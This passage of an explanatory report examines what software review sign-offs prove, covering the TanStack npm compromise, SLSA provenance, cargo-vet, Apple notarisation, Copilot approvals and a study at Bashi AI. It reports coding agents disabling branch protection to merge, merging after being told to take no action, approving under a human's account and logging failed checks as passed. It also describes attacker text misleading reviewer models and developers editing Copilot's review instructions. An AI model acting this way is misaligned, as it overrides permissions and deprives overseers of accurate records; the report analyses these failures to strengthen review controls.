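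SLSA concludes that no policy applied to the attestation alone could have protected the consumer. But there was evidence of the attack in the workflow and npm records. The attacker's code broke TanStack's tests, so the release workflow skipped its publish step and both runs ended with the status "failure". Yet new packages appeared on npm during those runs. Anyone who compared the two sets of records would have found versions published by a workflow that had never reached its publish step.

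Standard tools for checking SLSA provenance do not read the status of a run. The provenance could not have included the final status either, because the first uploads reached npm eight seconds before the first run ended. To use the final status, a consumer would have to wait for the run to finish or check again later.

SLSA estimates that an alert on packages published from failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes and could have shortened the exposure by hours. TanStack's timeline suggests that an alert when the first run failed would have gained the team only roughly 40 minutes, because an outside researcher reported the packages at about 19:50 and a maintainer responded at about 20:00. Removing the packages took longer than noticing them because npm does not let maintainers withdraw a package that others depend on, so TanStack had to wait for npm's staff.

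The signal also depended on the attacker carelessly breaking the tests, which TanStack lists under what it "got lucky on". If the tests had passed, both runs could have succeeded. An alert on this signal would also raise false alarms, since a run can publish properly and then fail at a later, harmless step.

Even so, the comparison takes little work, and an agent pipeline can make a similar one. In the file-transfer example, the release agent could confirm that the reviewer's job finished normally and that the approval came from the step meant to issue approvals. If the job crashed but an approval exists anyway, the agent should hold the patch.

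TanStack also pointed out that nobody has to review each release before it is published. Once a project has named a workflow as its trusted publisher, any code running in that workflow can obtain a token and publish. *npm Adds 2FA-Gated Publishing and Package Install Controls Against Supply Chain Attacks* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes staged publishing, which npm introduced later in May. It holds each upload in a queue until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor.

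This would have stopped the attacker from releasing the packages without a maintainer's approval. However, the maintainers had just merged two fixes and would have been expecting new versions. A maintainer who approved the queue without opening the packages would have released the malware, and npm would have correctly recorded that a person approved it.

### Independent rebuilding

A consumer can also get evidence from outside the pipeline, from a rebuilder. A rebuilder is an independent party that builds a package from the same source on its own machines and publishes the result in its own repository. It does not use the original project's cache, so the files the attacker planted in TanStack's cache would not have reached it. Consumers who took their packages from the rebuilder would have avoided this malware.

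If a build is reproducible, meaning that the same inputs always give bit-for-bit identical output, anyone can rebuild the package and compare its digest with the original's. A clean rebuild of TanStack's source would not have contained the attacker's script, so the digests would have differed. The comparison does not require recognising malware or trusting the original signer.

The protection depends on how independent the rebuilder is. SLSA gives the example of several rebuilders that run the same pipeline software. If a build request can exploit a flaw in that software, an attacker can compromise all of them, and their matching results will look like strong confirmation. Rebuilding also does not detect bad source code. An independent rebuild of the file-transfer program would still include the patch that skips the certificate check.

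Independence also matters when a company asks a second model to confirm a review. Two copies of one model have the same weaknesses, and if they read the same ticket, they also read the same attacker's text, so a sentence that misleads one may well mislead the other. Agreement is stronger evidence if the second reviewer is a different model and starts from a different source, such as the support desk's records instead of the ticket.

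### Isolating a reviewer that signs its verdicts

An attestation's reliability is limited by how well its issuer is isolated, and a reviewer model can easily be less isolated than TanStack's release build. Suppose the file-transfer company lets its reviewer run the patch's tests, which means running code from the patch. If the tests run on the machine that holds the reviewer's signing key, a malicious patch can read the key and sign its own approval, much as the attacker's code used the release build's token.

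The company can prevent this by following the level 3 rules. A separate service should run the tests, and another should hold the key and sign. The signing service should fill in the patch's digest, the model version and the time from its own records, not the model's output. Each review should start in a clean environment, with no cache or notes that an earlier review could have altered. SLSA applies its requirements to every system that informs the provenance, which for a reviewer would include the harness and any tool that fetches documents for it.

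These measures protect everything in the sign-off except the verdict. A build platform can record a file's digest without the file's contents affecting how it does so, but a reviewer model's verdict has to depend on the patch and the ticket. If an attacker wrote any of that text, it can influence the verdict no matter how the keys and machines are set up.

For a risky change, the release agent should therefore require evidence that doesn't depend on how a ticket is worded. For example, an ordinary program could hold every patch that touches the certificate check until a person has looked at it, whatever the customer's bug report claims about the support desk.

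## Two schemes that limit what a review claims: cargo-vet and Apple notarisation

TanStack's provenance was accurate, but readers could easily read too much into it. Two established schemes try to limit such misreadings by defining narrowly what a pass means. Mozilla's cargo-vet tool records people's reviews of Rust packages and requires each reviewer to name the criteria they applied. Apple's notarisation is an automated malware scan of Mac software, and millions of people rely on the result without knowing anything about the developer.

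### Named criteria in cargo-vet

Rust programmers publish packages, called crates, on a public registry, crates.io. A project that uses cargo-vet keeps a file of audits. Each audit lists a crate, the versions covered and the criteria the auditor judged them to meet. When someone proposes a change to the project's dependencies, cargo-vet checks the dependencies against the file and rejects the change if a required audit is missing.

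Mozilla's *Built-In Criteria* defines two criteria:

- `safe-to-run` means that a developer can compile, run and test the crate on a workstation without surprises, such as the crate installing software or mining cryptocurrency.
- `safe-to-deploy` means that the crate will not introduce a serious security vulnerability into production software exposed to untrusted input.

`safe-to-deploy` implies `safe-to-run`, so a crate audited for deployment also passes where a project only needs to run it.

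The definition of `safe-to-deploy` also requires the auditor to understand every "unsafe" block, where Rust relaxes its usual memory protections, and every use of powerful functions such as file access. It does not require a full review of the crate's logic, so a crate that rounds currency amounts wrongly could still meet the definition.

Projects can add their own criteria. Mozilla's *Audit Criteria* gives the example of `crypto-reviewed`, which means one of a project's designated experts has checked the cryptographic code for correctness. Google's Fuchsia operating system has criteria that grade the risk from unsafe code. Only designated specialists may certify these criteria, unless the crate contains no unsafe code. Any trusted Fuchsia developer may certify the built-in criteria.

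The project that uses a crate decides which criteria the crate must meet. By default, cargo-vet requires `safe-to-deploy` for crates that go into the product and `safe-to-run` for those used only in tests. Google's *Open sourcing our Rust crate audits* (2023) describes the same division of work, in which a person records a crate's properties and the tool checks whether they meet the project's requirements.

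A shared label doesn't guarantee that everyone does the same review. Wasmtime is a program that runs WebAssembly code, and its *Coding guidelines* tell maintainers to look for signs of a supply-chain attack and not to review for correctness. A crate with an honest mistake in an unsafe block could therefore pass this review but fail Mozilla's definition of `safe-to-deploy`. Other organisations import Wasmtime's audits, so the difference affects them too.

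cargo-vet also can't establish who did the review. According to Mozilla's *Performing Audits*, the auditor types "yes" to a statement beginning "I, Alice, certify that I have audited". The tool takes the name from the user's Git settings. If Alice's coding agent runs the command on her machine, the audit will probably carry her name, whether or not she has read the crate. Mozilla's *FAQ* explains that cargo-vet has no separate system for identity and authentication, because it treats audits as belonging to the organisation. The protection comes from controlling who may edit the audit file.

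Mozilla's *Curating Your Audit Set* explains that this control is needed because when someone submits an audit, "there is no real way to check their work". It recommends accepting audits only from people the project would allow to approve a stranger's patch without a second reviewer. A company could apply the same test before letting a model write audits.

### When a chain of difference audits covers a version

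Most crates change little between versions, so cargo-vet lets an auditor review only the changes. A full audit certifies a whole version, while a difference audit certifies that the changes from one version to another preserve the stated criteria. Mozilla's *Cargo Vet* makes clear that this second claim is conditional, meaning that the new version can pass if the old one did.

For a difference audit, Mozilla's *Audit Entries* requires the auditor to establish that the new version still has the property, not just that the changes contain no obvious problem. A one-line change can be harmless or dangerous depending on the code around it, so the auditor may have to read part of the old version as well.

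Mozilla's *The Cargo Vet Algorithm* treats versions as points and audits as arrows between them. A full audit is an arrow from an empty package, written ∅ here. Version v passes for criterion c if there is an unbroken path

∅ → v₁ → v₂ → … → v

in which every arrow certifies c, either directly or by implication. The reasoning resembles a proof by induction, with a full audit as the base case and each difference audit as a step.

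The sample file in Mozilla's *Recording Audits* includes these entries for two crates, `bar` and `foo`, all for `safe-to-deploy`:

- A full audit of `bar` 1.2.3
- A difference audit of `bar` from 1.2.3 to 1.2.4
- A full audit of `bar` 2.1.3
- A difference audit of `bar` from 2.1.3 back to 2.1.1
- A difference audit of `foo` from 0.2.1 to 0.3.1

Suppose a project wants to deploy one of the following versions:

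| Version in use | Path | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| `bar` 1.2.4 | ∅ → 1.2.3 → 1.2.4 | Yes |
| `bar` 1.2.5 | The path stops at 1.2.4 | No |
| `bar` 2.1.1 | ∅ → 2.1.3 → 2.1.1 | Yes, because arrows may run backwards |
| `bar` 2.1.2 | No arrow reaches it | No, although 2.1.1 and 2.1.3 are both covered |
| `foo` 0.3.1 | Nothing connects ∅ to 0.2.1 | No |

For `foo`, someone reviewed every line that changed between the two versions, but no record shows that anyone reviewed the unchanged lines. Similarly, the reviewer model in the file-transfer example compared a patch with a ticket, so its approval is at most a difference audit, and malicious code already in the program would survive any number of such approvals.

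cargo-vet searches for a path separately for each criterion. If the difference audit from `bar` 1.2.3 to 1.2.4 certified only `safe-to-run`, the project could use 1.2.4 in its tests but could not deploy it. If no path exists, cargo-vet works out which missing review would be the shortest. In one of Mozilla's examples, a developer can cover a new version by reading 10 changed lines, whereas a crate with no earlier audit requires reading 2,033.

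This saves a lot of work, but one careless audit can affect every later version that depends on it. The arrows also connect version numbers, not digests. That works for crates.io, where a name and version identify one package, but Mozilla acknowledges that it may fail for unpublished or modified packages.

Firefox has several modified packages, and its settings, which Searchfox displays, make cargo-vet treat certain local copies as if they came from crates.io. A note beside one reads that it is the original code "with a fix for rust 1.89". An audit of the published version can then count for a copy the auditor never saw, and a reader has to rely on the note to learn about the difference.

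### Exemptions and unreviewed code

An exemption lets a project use a crate that nobody has audited. When cargo-vet is first installed, it exempts all the project's existing dependencies. According to Mozilla's *How it Works*, setup therefore takes about five minutes, and the team can work through the backlog later.

The path search counts an exemption as a full audit. If the project exempted `foo` 0.2.1, then `foo` 0.3.1 would pass, even though 0.2.1 was still unreviewed. Mozilla argues that reviewing changes to an unknown base still protects against future attacks. This is true of malicious code added after 0.2.1, but not of anything that was already there.

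If cargo-vet passes, each third-party crate either has the required audits or has an exemption. The project's files show which, but someone who sees only the green tick can't tell.

Wasmtime keeps exemptions strictly separate from audits. Its maintainers may exempt a crate without review if it gets at least 10,000 downloads a day. They assume somebody would notice an attack on such a popular crate during the two weeks or more that Wasmtime's changes take to reach a release. But they may not record the exemption as an audit, "because the crate is, in fact, not vetted". An agent pipeline could likewise record "nobody checked this, but we accept the risk" separately from "approved".

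The ease of adding exemptions is also a weakness. Mozilla's list of commands includes one that adds whatever exemptions are needed to make the check pass. A coding agent told to fix a failing check could run that command and report success. The new exemptions would still appear in the project's files, so the project should require a responsible person to approve changes to those files.

### Trust in a publisher, with an end date

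Auditing every release is tedious when an organisation publishes often, so cargo-vet offers the wildcard audit, which covers every version of a crate that a particular account publishes between two dates. Mozilla's *Wildcard Audit Entries* describes it as vouching for the whole release process. Vouching for TanStack's release process in this way would have covered the malicious versions it produced.

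A project can also declare that it trusts an outside developer's releases. Mozilla's *Trusting Publishers* calls such a trust entry "fundamentally a heuristic", because nobody consults the developer, who may not have written or reviewed all the code. Other projects can import wildcard audits but see trust entries only as suggestions, as Wasmtime developer alexcrichton (2024) noted when converting Wasmtime's entries from one type to the other.

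Both types need an end date, which for a wildcard audit can be at most one year ahead. A wildcard audit covers only versions published before its end date, and those versions stay covered after the date passes.

On August 21, 2025, kasferdowsi (2025), an outside user, reported in *Update expired audits* that many of Wasmtime's audits had ended on July 30, so users could not import them for new versions. Wasmtime's own checks had also begun to fail. Twelve minutes before that report, alexcrichton (2025) had proposed *Renew expiring cargo vet audits*, a change produced by a command that moves the end dates forward. The change got its first review about a minute after it was opened and was merged after about half an hour.

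The end date forced somebody to act, but not necessarily to reconsider whether the release process still deserved trust. Nobody could have re-examined that process in a minute. The people involved may have known that nothing relevant had changed, but the renewed entry looks the same whether someone investigated the release process or just ran the command.

### Imported audits and violation records

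A project can import another organisation's audits by adding the address of its audit file. Firefox, for example, imports audits from Google and the Bytecode Alliance, which develops Wasmtime.

Mozilla's *Importing Audits* describes two limits. First, a project imports only the other organisation's own audits, not those it has imported from elsewhere. This prevents the long chains of delegation that SLSA's verification summaries allow. Second, the built-in criteria carry over automatically, but a custom criterion has no effect until the importing project maps it to its own criteria. For example, another company's `reviewed` criterion would not satisfy a local requirement with the same name unless the project mapped it to that requirement.

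An auditor who finds a problem can record a violation, which gives a range of versions and the criteria they fail. It overrides any exemption. It can also conflict with an existing audit, depending on how the criteria imply one another:

| Violation recorded for | Audit certifies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `safe-to-deploy` | `safe-to-deploy` | Error |
| `safe-to-deploy` | `safe-to-run` | No conflict |
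| `safe-to-run` | `safe-to-deploy` | Error, because a crate that is unsafe to run cannot be safe to deploy |

When audits conflict, cargo-vet stops and leaves people to resolve the conflict. It does this even if the project no longer uses the disputed audit, because other projects may still import it. An agent pipeline with two reviewers could likewise hold any item they disagree on, whereas a simpler pipeline might accept the most recent verdict.

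Other projects receive a violation when cargo-vet next fetches the audit file. In locked mode, cargo-vet skips the fetch and uses the project's stored copy of the file. Once a project has the violation, cargo-vet only blocks the crate in that project's checks and does not affect software that customers have already installed.

### Recent changes around cargo-vet

cargo-vet itself has had few releases recently. Lib.rs' *cargo-vet* (2022) lists version 0.10.1 in February 2025 and 0.10.2 in January 2026, when the tool had about 13,900 downloads a month.

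The registry has become more useful to auditors. The Rust Blog's *crates.io development update* (July 2026) describes a viewer for the source code of published crates and a forthcoming one for the differences between versions. Auditors need the registry's copy because the code in a project's public repository may not match what its author uploaded.

OpenVet, a separate tool, breaks reviews into smaller claims. Where `safe-to-deploy` is a judgement that depends on context, OpenVet's standard claims are about observable properties, such as whether a crate contains memory-unsafe code or opens network connections. The consumer combines them into a requirement, for example:

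(not memory-unsafe-code) or reviewed-unsafe

Each claim can be true, false or unknown. A requirement passes only if at least one audit makes it true and none makes it false. Suppose a crate must either contain no memory-unsafe code or have had that code reviewed. If an audit states that the crate contains such code but not whether anyone reviewed it, the requirement becomes "false or unknown", which is unknown, so the crate fails unless another audit states that the code was reviewed. OpenVet also reports whether a failure came from missing information or from an audit that contradicts the requirement.

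An OpenVet auditor can therefore leave a question unanswered without a consumer mistaking the missing answer for a pass. SLSA's verification summary mostly doesn't allow this.

### What Apple certifies when it notarises software

Gatekeeper is the part of macOS that checks software downloaded from outside the App Store. By default, it requires a signature made with the developer's Apple-issued certificate, and notarisation by Apple. According to Apple's *App code signing process in macOS*, the signature shows that nobody has changed the software since the developer signed it, while notarisation shows that Apple received a copy to check and that "no known malware was found".

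The developer uploads the software, and an automated service scans it for malicious content and code-signing problems, usually in less than an hour. The service also requires certain protections, including the hardened runtime, a set of restrictions that macOS enforces while the program runs. But Apple relaxes some of its requirements for older software, so a pass doesn't prove that a program meets all of them.

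Apple's *Notarizing macOS software before distribution* states that notarisation "is not App Review", the process for apps in the App Store. Notarisation does not certify that a program works as advertised or is free of security flaws. Apple's *Q&A with the Mac notary service team* reminds developers that they are responsible for knowing what the software they build or sign does.

If the scan finds no problem, Apple issues a ticket and publishes it online. The developer or someone else in the distribution chain can also "staple" the ticket to the software, so that Gatekeeper can check it without an internet connection. Stapling doesn't invalidate the developer's signature. On first launch, Gatekeeper looks for a ticket online and on the software itself, then asks the user whether to open the program.

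The warning for software that fails this check is broader than the claim behind the ticket. According to Apple's *Notarization*, users read that Apple "could not verify" that the app "is free of malware", while the documentation uses the narrower phrase "known malware". A user who gets this warning for one app but not another could reasonably conclude that Apple has verified that the other is free of malware. The same warning also appears when a download is incomplete, so users can't tell from it which check failed.

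### Notarised malware and Apple's response

Malware that Apple's scan doesn't recognise can get a ticket. In August 2020 Peter Dantini and Patrick Wardle, a Mac security researcher, found notarised installers that posed as Adobe Flash Player and carried Shlayer, a common family of Mac adware. Apple revoked the developer's certificate on August 28. By August 30 the same campaign was distributing newly notarised copies, and Apple blocked those too.

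Readers commenting on *Apple repeatedly approved malware for Mac* (August 31, 2020) understood notarisation differently. One took the case as proof that Apple's approval of an app doesn't guarantee its safety, and drew a lesson about the App Store. Another replied that notarisation was only an automated scan, with no human review. A third observed that a real notary doesn't certify a document's contents either, only who signed it.

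Later cases were similar. In November 2024 the security company SentinelOne reported that attackers it linked to North Korea had used a notarised app against cryptocurrency businesses. Apple had notarised the app on October 19 and revoked its signature by the time of the report. In December 2025 Jamf, which makes software for managing Apple devices, described a notarised app that installed MacSync Stealer, a program that steals passwords and other data. Apple revoked the app's certificate after Jamf reported it.

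Nobody can calculate the scan's miss rate from such cases, since they leave out both the malware that Apple rejected and any notarised malware that is still undiscovered. The undiscovered malware could matter a great deal, because Apple can revoke notarisation quickly only once somebody has found the problem. Malwarebytes' *Apple's notarization process fails to protect* cites FruitFly, Mac malware that went undetected for at least 10 years.

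Apple can withdraw a pass in two ways. It can issue a revocation ticket, which identifies one app by its digest and overrides the original ticket still attached to the app. Or it can revoke the developer's certificate, which also affects other software signed with it, including legitimate programs. A revocation ticket is more precise, but a new build has a new digest and needs its own revocation ticket. Developers can also ask Apple to revoke tickets for unauthorised versions, for instance after someone steals their signing key.

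Macs receive revocation tickets in the background, much more often than they receive new signatures for XProtect, Apple's built-in malware detector. Gatekeeper can therefore block a revoked app even while the Mac is offline. But a Mac that has been offline since before the revocation won't have the ticket, so it would presumably still open the app.

Checking for withdrawals has drawbacks. macOS also checks online whether a developer's certificate is still valid, and in November 2020 critics objected to how it did so. According to The Eclectic Light Company's *A Short History of Malware Protection in macOS* (2021), Apple promised an encrypted protocol, better protection against server failures and a way for users to opt out. As far as its author knew in July 2021, Apple had not delivered any of these.

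### Choosing between criteria and a single pass

The two schemes make different demands on the relying party:

| | cargo-vet | Apple notarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what reviews | Usually a named person | An automated scan |
| What a pass claims | The criteria in the audit | Apple found no known malware |
| Who decides whether that is enough | The project that uses the crate | Apple sets the default, which users can usually override |
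| How the record identifies the item | Name and version number | Digest |
| How a withdrawal takes effect | At the next check that has the violation record | When Gatekeeper checks the app at launch |

A single "pass" result makes sense for Apple because most Mac users could not choose sensibly among several technical criteria. That reason doesn't apply to a release agent, which can compare a list of criteria with its own requirements almost as easily as it can read "approved". Deciding what those requirements should be is harder, and cargo-vet's default of `safe-to-deploy` helps projects that have not thought about it.

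Apple's way of withdrawing approval is harder to copy, because it depends on Apple controlling both the tickets and the software that checks them on every Mac. In the file-transfer example, the only check happens before release. If the reviewer model's operator withdrew the approval an hour later, the release agent could stop shipping the patch, but customers who already had it would keep running a program that skips the certificate check.

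## Pull request approvals given by AI: GitHub Copilot and the Bashi AI audit

cargo-vet makes reviewers name the criteria they applied, and Apple publishes a definition of what its scan covers. A GitHub approval comes with neither. Companies nevertheless use these approvals to decide which changes may enter a product, and since September 2026 GitHub's own AI reviewer, Copilot, has been able to supply them. Copilot at least approves under its own name. At Bashi AI, a London startup preparing for an audit, agents submitted approvals through a person's account.

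### What an approval contains and how GitHub counts it

Before someone merges a pull request into the main branch, other developers can review it. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews* lists what a program can read about each review. Four fields matter for an approval:

| Field | What it holds | What a reader can't learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| `user` | The account that submitted the review | Whether a person or an agent was using the account |
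| `state` | The verdict, such as APPROVED or CHANGES_REQUESTED | What the reviewer checked |
| `commit_id` | The revision that the review applies to | How much of the revision the reviewer read |
| `submitted_at` | The time of submission | How long the review took |

A review can also have a free-text body. GitHub requires one when a reviewer comments or requests changes, but not when they approve, so a reviewer can approve without saying what the approval covers.

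If a program submits a review without naming a commit, GitHub fills in the revision field with the latest one. Suppose the reviewer model in the file-transfer example reads the patch, and the coding agent then pushes its formatting fix. If the reviewer now approves without naming a commit, GitHub will attach the approval to a revision that the reviewer never saw.

Administrators can protect a branch with rules that a pull request must satisfy before anyone can merge it. These rules typically require one approval from an account other than the author's and a pass from a named check, such as the test suite. GitHub can also dismiss approvals when someone pushes new commits. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a more selective rule that can require, for example, two reviews from the security team for changes to authentication files.

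These rules count the `state` field and ignore the body, so an approval that says "I only looked at the tests" counts as much as one given after a day's careful reading.

### Copilot's assessments and approvals

In *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, published on September 1, 2026, GitHub announced that every Copilot review now includes an approval assessment, which states whether Copilot considers the pull request ready. The assessment does not count towards the required approvals. If an administrator allows it, Copilot can also submit an actual approval, which counts like a colleague's. Both may rest on the same evidence, since the administrator's setting changes only whether Copilot's verdict can count towards the required approvals.

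Copilot's approvals are off by default and still in public preview. An enterprise can keep them off everywhere or leave the choice to its organisations, which can leave it to the administrators of each repository. Those administrators can also choose which file paths Copilot may approve. GitHub dismisses Copilot's approval if someone pushes new commits, and a developer can then ask Copilot for another review.

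The path limits are the most useful of these controls because they restrict how harmful a change Copilot could let through, provided the paths separate harmless files from dangerous ones.

Without such limits, an approval can cover files that Copilot never reviewed. GitHub excludes some file types from Copilot's reviews, including log files, SVG images and dependency files such as `package.json`, which lists the outside packages a program uses, but the approval still applies to the whole revision. A pull request could combine a tidy code change with a new entry in `package.json` for a malicious package, and someone relying on the approval could wrongly assume that Copilot had reviewed both. An administrator can guard against this by leaving dependency files out of the paths Copilot may approve.

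The depth of the review varies too. At the Lite level, Copilot checks quickly for common problems, typically using $0.05 to $1 of credits. At Balanced, the default, a stronger model spends longer on complex or security-sensitive code, using $0.25 to $5. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) describes a newer level, Adaptive, which reviews routine changes quickly. If the service that runs Copilot's tools fails, Copilot still reviews the code, but without those tools. Copilot's overview comment shows the effort level, but the branch rule counts every approval equally.

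A more serious weakness is that a developer who submits a change can also edit the instructions Copilot follows when reviewing it. Projects can store these instructions, such as a security checklist, in their repositories. GitHub explains that Copilot reads them from the branch under review so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. This is convenient when Copilot only comments, but when it can approve, developers can influence the approval of their own changes. SLSA's definition of a trusted robot requires that nobody can influence its codebase unilaterally, and instructions that a developer can rewrite in the same pull request do not meet the spirit of that requirement. Reading the instructions from the main branch would prevent this, though the text of the patch could still mislead the model.

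Copilot has access to more evidence than the reviewer in the file-transfer example. If the pull request mentions a ticket number and the company has connected its ticket system, Copilot can open the ticket, and its session log shows which tools it used. But Copilot doesn't see replies to its own comments, so if a colleague replied that the support desk had never given the advice about certificates, only other people could read it.

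Copilot can also resolve its own comments. When a developer pushes a commit that addresses one, Copilot marks it as resolved during its next review, according to GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026). Some teams block merging until every comment is resolved. In their repositories, Copilot could raise a problem, decide that the developer had fixed it and approve the result without anyone else agreeing.

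An agent may also have written the change. GitHub has extended full Copilot reviews to pull requests by its coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, and has removed an earlier limit of 300 files or 20,000 lines. If Copilot's approval is enough to merge such a pull request, it can be merged without a person reading any of it.

GitHub's announcement gives no error rate for approvals, and GitHub advises users in its documentation to add a human review because Copilot can miss problems. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* explains that the company tunes Copilot for accuracy, signal and speed because it found that developers want feedback that helps them move a pull request forward quickly. That is sensible for a reviewer that comments, but one that approves also needs to miss very few serious faults, and training it to make fewer comments could cause it to miss more.

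In October, *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) presented GitHub's open benchmark for code review agents, built on representative pull requests. A company deciding whether to let a model approve pull requests most needs to know what share of faulty ones the model would pass. A benchmark that scores only the quality of comments would not measure this, because a reviewer can make several good comments, miss a serious fault, and still approve the change.

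### The approval rule at Bashi AI

In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) studied approvals at Bashi AI, where he is the technical lead. The company builds software that reads borrowers' confidential financial documents for credit funds. Prospective clients wanted to know how it protects those documents, so the company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a service company controls its systems and data.

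Under SOC 2 criterion CC8.1, a company should authorise, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way. The criterion does not require two people to review each change. Bashi AI chose to show compliance through approvals by someone other than the change's author, which made the auditor a relying party for every approval on GitHub.

Manji and two engineers worked on the software. Manji ran many sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in parallel. Some wrote code, one managed the merges, and one reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals. The agents had no GitHub accounts of their own and all used Manji's.

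Manji analysed all 786 pull requests that the team merged between July 21 and October 16, 2026, and linked 657 to agents. Of these, 229 carried an explicit marker, such as a line naming an agent as co-author, and his account had opened the other 428. The link to agents is inferred for those 428, but it is well supported. Transcripts survived for 342 of them and showed an agent session opening 330.

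### Recomputing whether the rule held

For each merge, Manji tested what he calls the core gate property. Let *h* be the pull request's final revision and *t* the time of the merge. The property holds if both of these statements are true:

- **Approved:** an account other than the author's approved *h* before *t*, and the approval was still in force at *t*.
- **Checked:** among the runs of the required check on *h* that started before *t*, the latest one succeeded and finished before *t*.

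An approval of an earlier revision does not meet the first condition, and a test that passes after the merge does not meet the second. Manji retrieved every run of the check because GitHub returns only the latest by default, which can hide an earlier failure. The calculation took about a thousand requests to GitHub, so a company could repeat it regularly.

GitHub enforces both conditions itself while branch protection is on. The recalculation is useful because it doesn't assume that protection was on. Leaving out pull requests from a bot that updates dependencies, Manji found:

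| Period and destination | Merges | Merges with the property |
|---|---|---|
| Setup, to September 27 | 391 | 103 |
| Transition, September 28 to October 2 | 59 | 41 |
| Enforced, from October 3, main branch | 263 | 263 |
| Enforced, from October 3, other branches | 10 | 4 |

During setup, missing approvals caused most of the failures, because administrators could merge without one. By the transition the team had adopted the rule, but agents repeatedly switched it off. On September 29 a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. Over the next two days, under a recorded emergency change, scripts exempted administrators from the rule before individual merges and restored it afterwards. Of the 18 merges without the property in this period, 14 were approved later and four never were.

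The agents could do this because Manji's account could change the protection rules as well as approve and merge. Instructions did not constrain the agents as reliably as restricted permissions would have. In August, one session merged two pull requests even though Manji had told it to do research and take no action.

### 71 approvals with an unknown decider

From October 3, protection stayed on and all 263 merges into the main branch had the property. An engineer's account had given a valid approval for 192 of them. For the other 71, or 27%, the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and agent sessions had submitted all of those approvals. In 57 of those 71, the change itself also carried an agent's marker. For these 57, GitHub's record showed one colleague approving another's work, although an agent had helped write the change and an agent had submitted the approval.

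For some of those 71 changes, Manji decided to accept the change and had a session pass on his approval. For others, he left the decision to a session he had assigned to look for faults. He kept no record of which changes he had decided on himself, and GitHub's record is the same in both cases. The transcripts show which commands the agents issued but not who decided to accept each change.

A GitHub approval therefore shows which account approved a change, but not who decided to approve it. SLSA's two-party review depends on who decided, and so would an auditor who took the approvals as evidence that Manji had accepted each change. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 had reached production, where Manji expects an auditor to look. He proposes telling the auditor about approvals submitted by agents and keeping a record that someone with authority owned each decision.

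Of the 88 approval commands that Manji found for his account since September 28, 57 ran a script that approved only after every check on the exact revision had passed. These approvals are good evidence that the checks passed, but a release agent could learn that from the checks themselves, and an auditor wants an approval to add someone's judgement.

The 192 approvals from engineers' accounts are also an imperfect comparison group. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines. One engineer, whom he calls E1, reported that review agents read the changes, run the tests and draft the review. E1 then examines their findings and decides what to post. The two engineers rated the statement that they read and understood every changed line of agent-built pull requests. E1 gave it 3 out of 5 and the other engineer gave it 4.

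This division of work can still produce a good review. E1 found a test that had passed in the official check but failed in three of five local runs, and the author fixed it before the merge. Both engineers said reviewing helped most when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or boundary values. But checking an agent's findings may not reveal what the agent overlooked.

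The count of 71 is fairly reliable for this repository, because the platform's records and the transcripts agree. A hand check of 15 randomly sampled approvals that Manji had matched to agent commands confirmed all 15. It remains unknown how common the practice is elsewhere. The study covers one repository at one company, and its enforced period lasted two weeks.

Manji was also auditing his own account. He directed the agents, held the administrator rights and selected the incidents to report, and Claude helped with the analysis and the writing. He manages the two engineers whose answers he used. He had no access to GitHub's audit log and relied on a change log that agents had helped to write, although he checked each result about the rule against GitHub's own records. No auditor has assessed the evidence. An engineer could test the main result by rerunning the calculation.

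### Old approvals, false passes and conditions

GitHub's dismissal rule did its job on the protected branches. From September 28 it dismissed 106 approvals, on 84 of the 332 pull requests that didn't come from the dependency bot, because the final revision had changed. The causes were:

| What changed the revision | Dismissed approvals |
|---|---|
| Someone rewrote the branch's history | 51 |
| Someone brought the branch up to date with the main branch | 29 |
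| Someone added new commits | 26 |

Reviewers reapproved 83 of the 84 pull requests before the merge. The other, a release during the emergency, received approval five hours late.

A fresh approval shows that someone accepted the new revision, but not that they read the change again. E1 described approving an unchanged patch after a branch update as "close to zero effort". That is reasonable when nothing relevant has changed, but a program reading the record can't distinguish such an approval from a new review. If reviewers have to approve again after every routine update, they may also get into the habit of approving without looking.

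Approvals stayed valid on branches that the rule didn't cover. On October 14, an agent combined seven pull requests into an eighth by merging each into the next, all within 58 seconds. An engineer had approved all eight, but each merge changed the next pull request in the chain. The agent therefore merged six of the seven on approvals of older revisions, minutes before their tests started.

This broke no rule, because the team had decided to control only what entered the main branch and production. The eighth pull request did go to the main branch, so GitHub dismissed its old approval. The engineer approved the combined change, 1,325 lines in 56 files, about half an hour after the agent had finished. Someone who exported the review history would still find the six outdated approvals and could easily count them as valid.

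A different error occurred on October 1, while protection was off for the emergency. A merge script recorded four pull requests as having passed their tests, and the change log listed all four as "green". Three had failed the required check, and the fourth had no run that started before the merge. After someone had rerun a failed job, the script read a combined status instead of the required check's result.

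The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on the main branch that day, so the four changes may not have caused the failure. The log was still wrong, and an agent that relied on it would have repeated a false claim even with no attacker involved and no misjudgement by a reviewer. The team corrected the script to read the required check for the exact revision.

The clearest case of an approval losing its meaning came just after the study's cutoff. On October 16, E1 approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition". The precondition was to fix a figure that the software would otherwise accept as valid, and a separate issue tracked the fix. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged both pull requests before anyone made the fix. E1 later opened a pull request with the fix for one of the two.

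E1 had stated the condition honestly in the review, where anyone could read it, but the merge rule checked only for APPROVED. Under such a rule, a reviewer who needs a condition met should select "request changes" and approve once it is met, as Manji recommends. This adds a round of review, but if someone forgets the condition, the merge is delayed instead of going through.

### The Linux kernel's rule for human sign-offs

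Linux developers use a different kind of sign-off. They add a "Signed-off-by" line to a patch to certify the Developer Certificate of Origin, which states that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this line because only humans can legally certify the statement. The person who submits the patch must review all AI-generated code, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution.

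The rule allows AI-written code. A 2026 version of the Linux kernel document asks contributors to credit the tool in an "Assisted-by" line, with the agent's name and the model's version. The agent's part and the person's responsibility appear on separate lines, whereas at Bashi AI a single approval from Manji's account could represent either.

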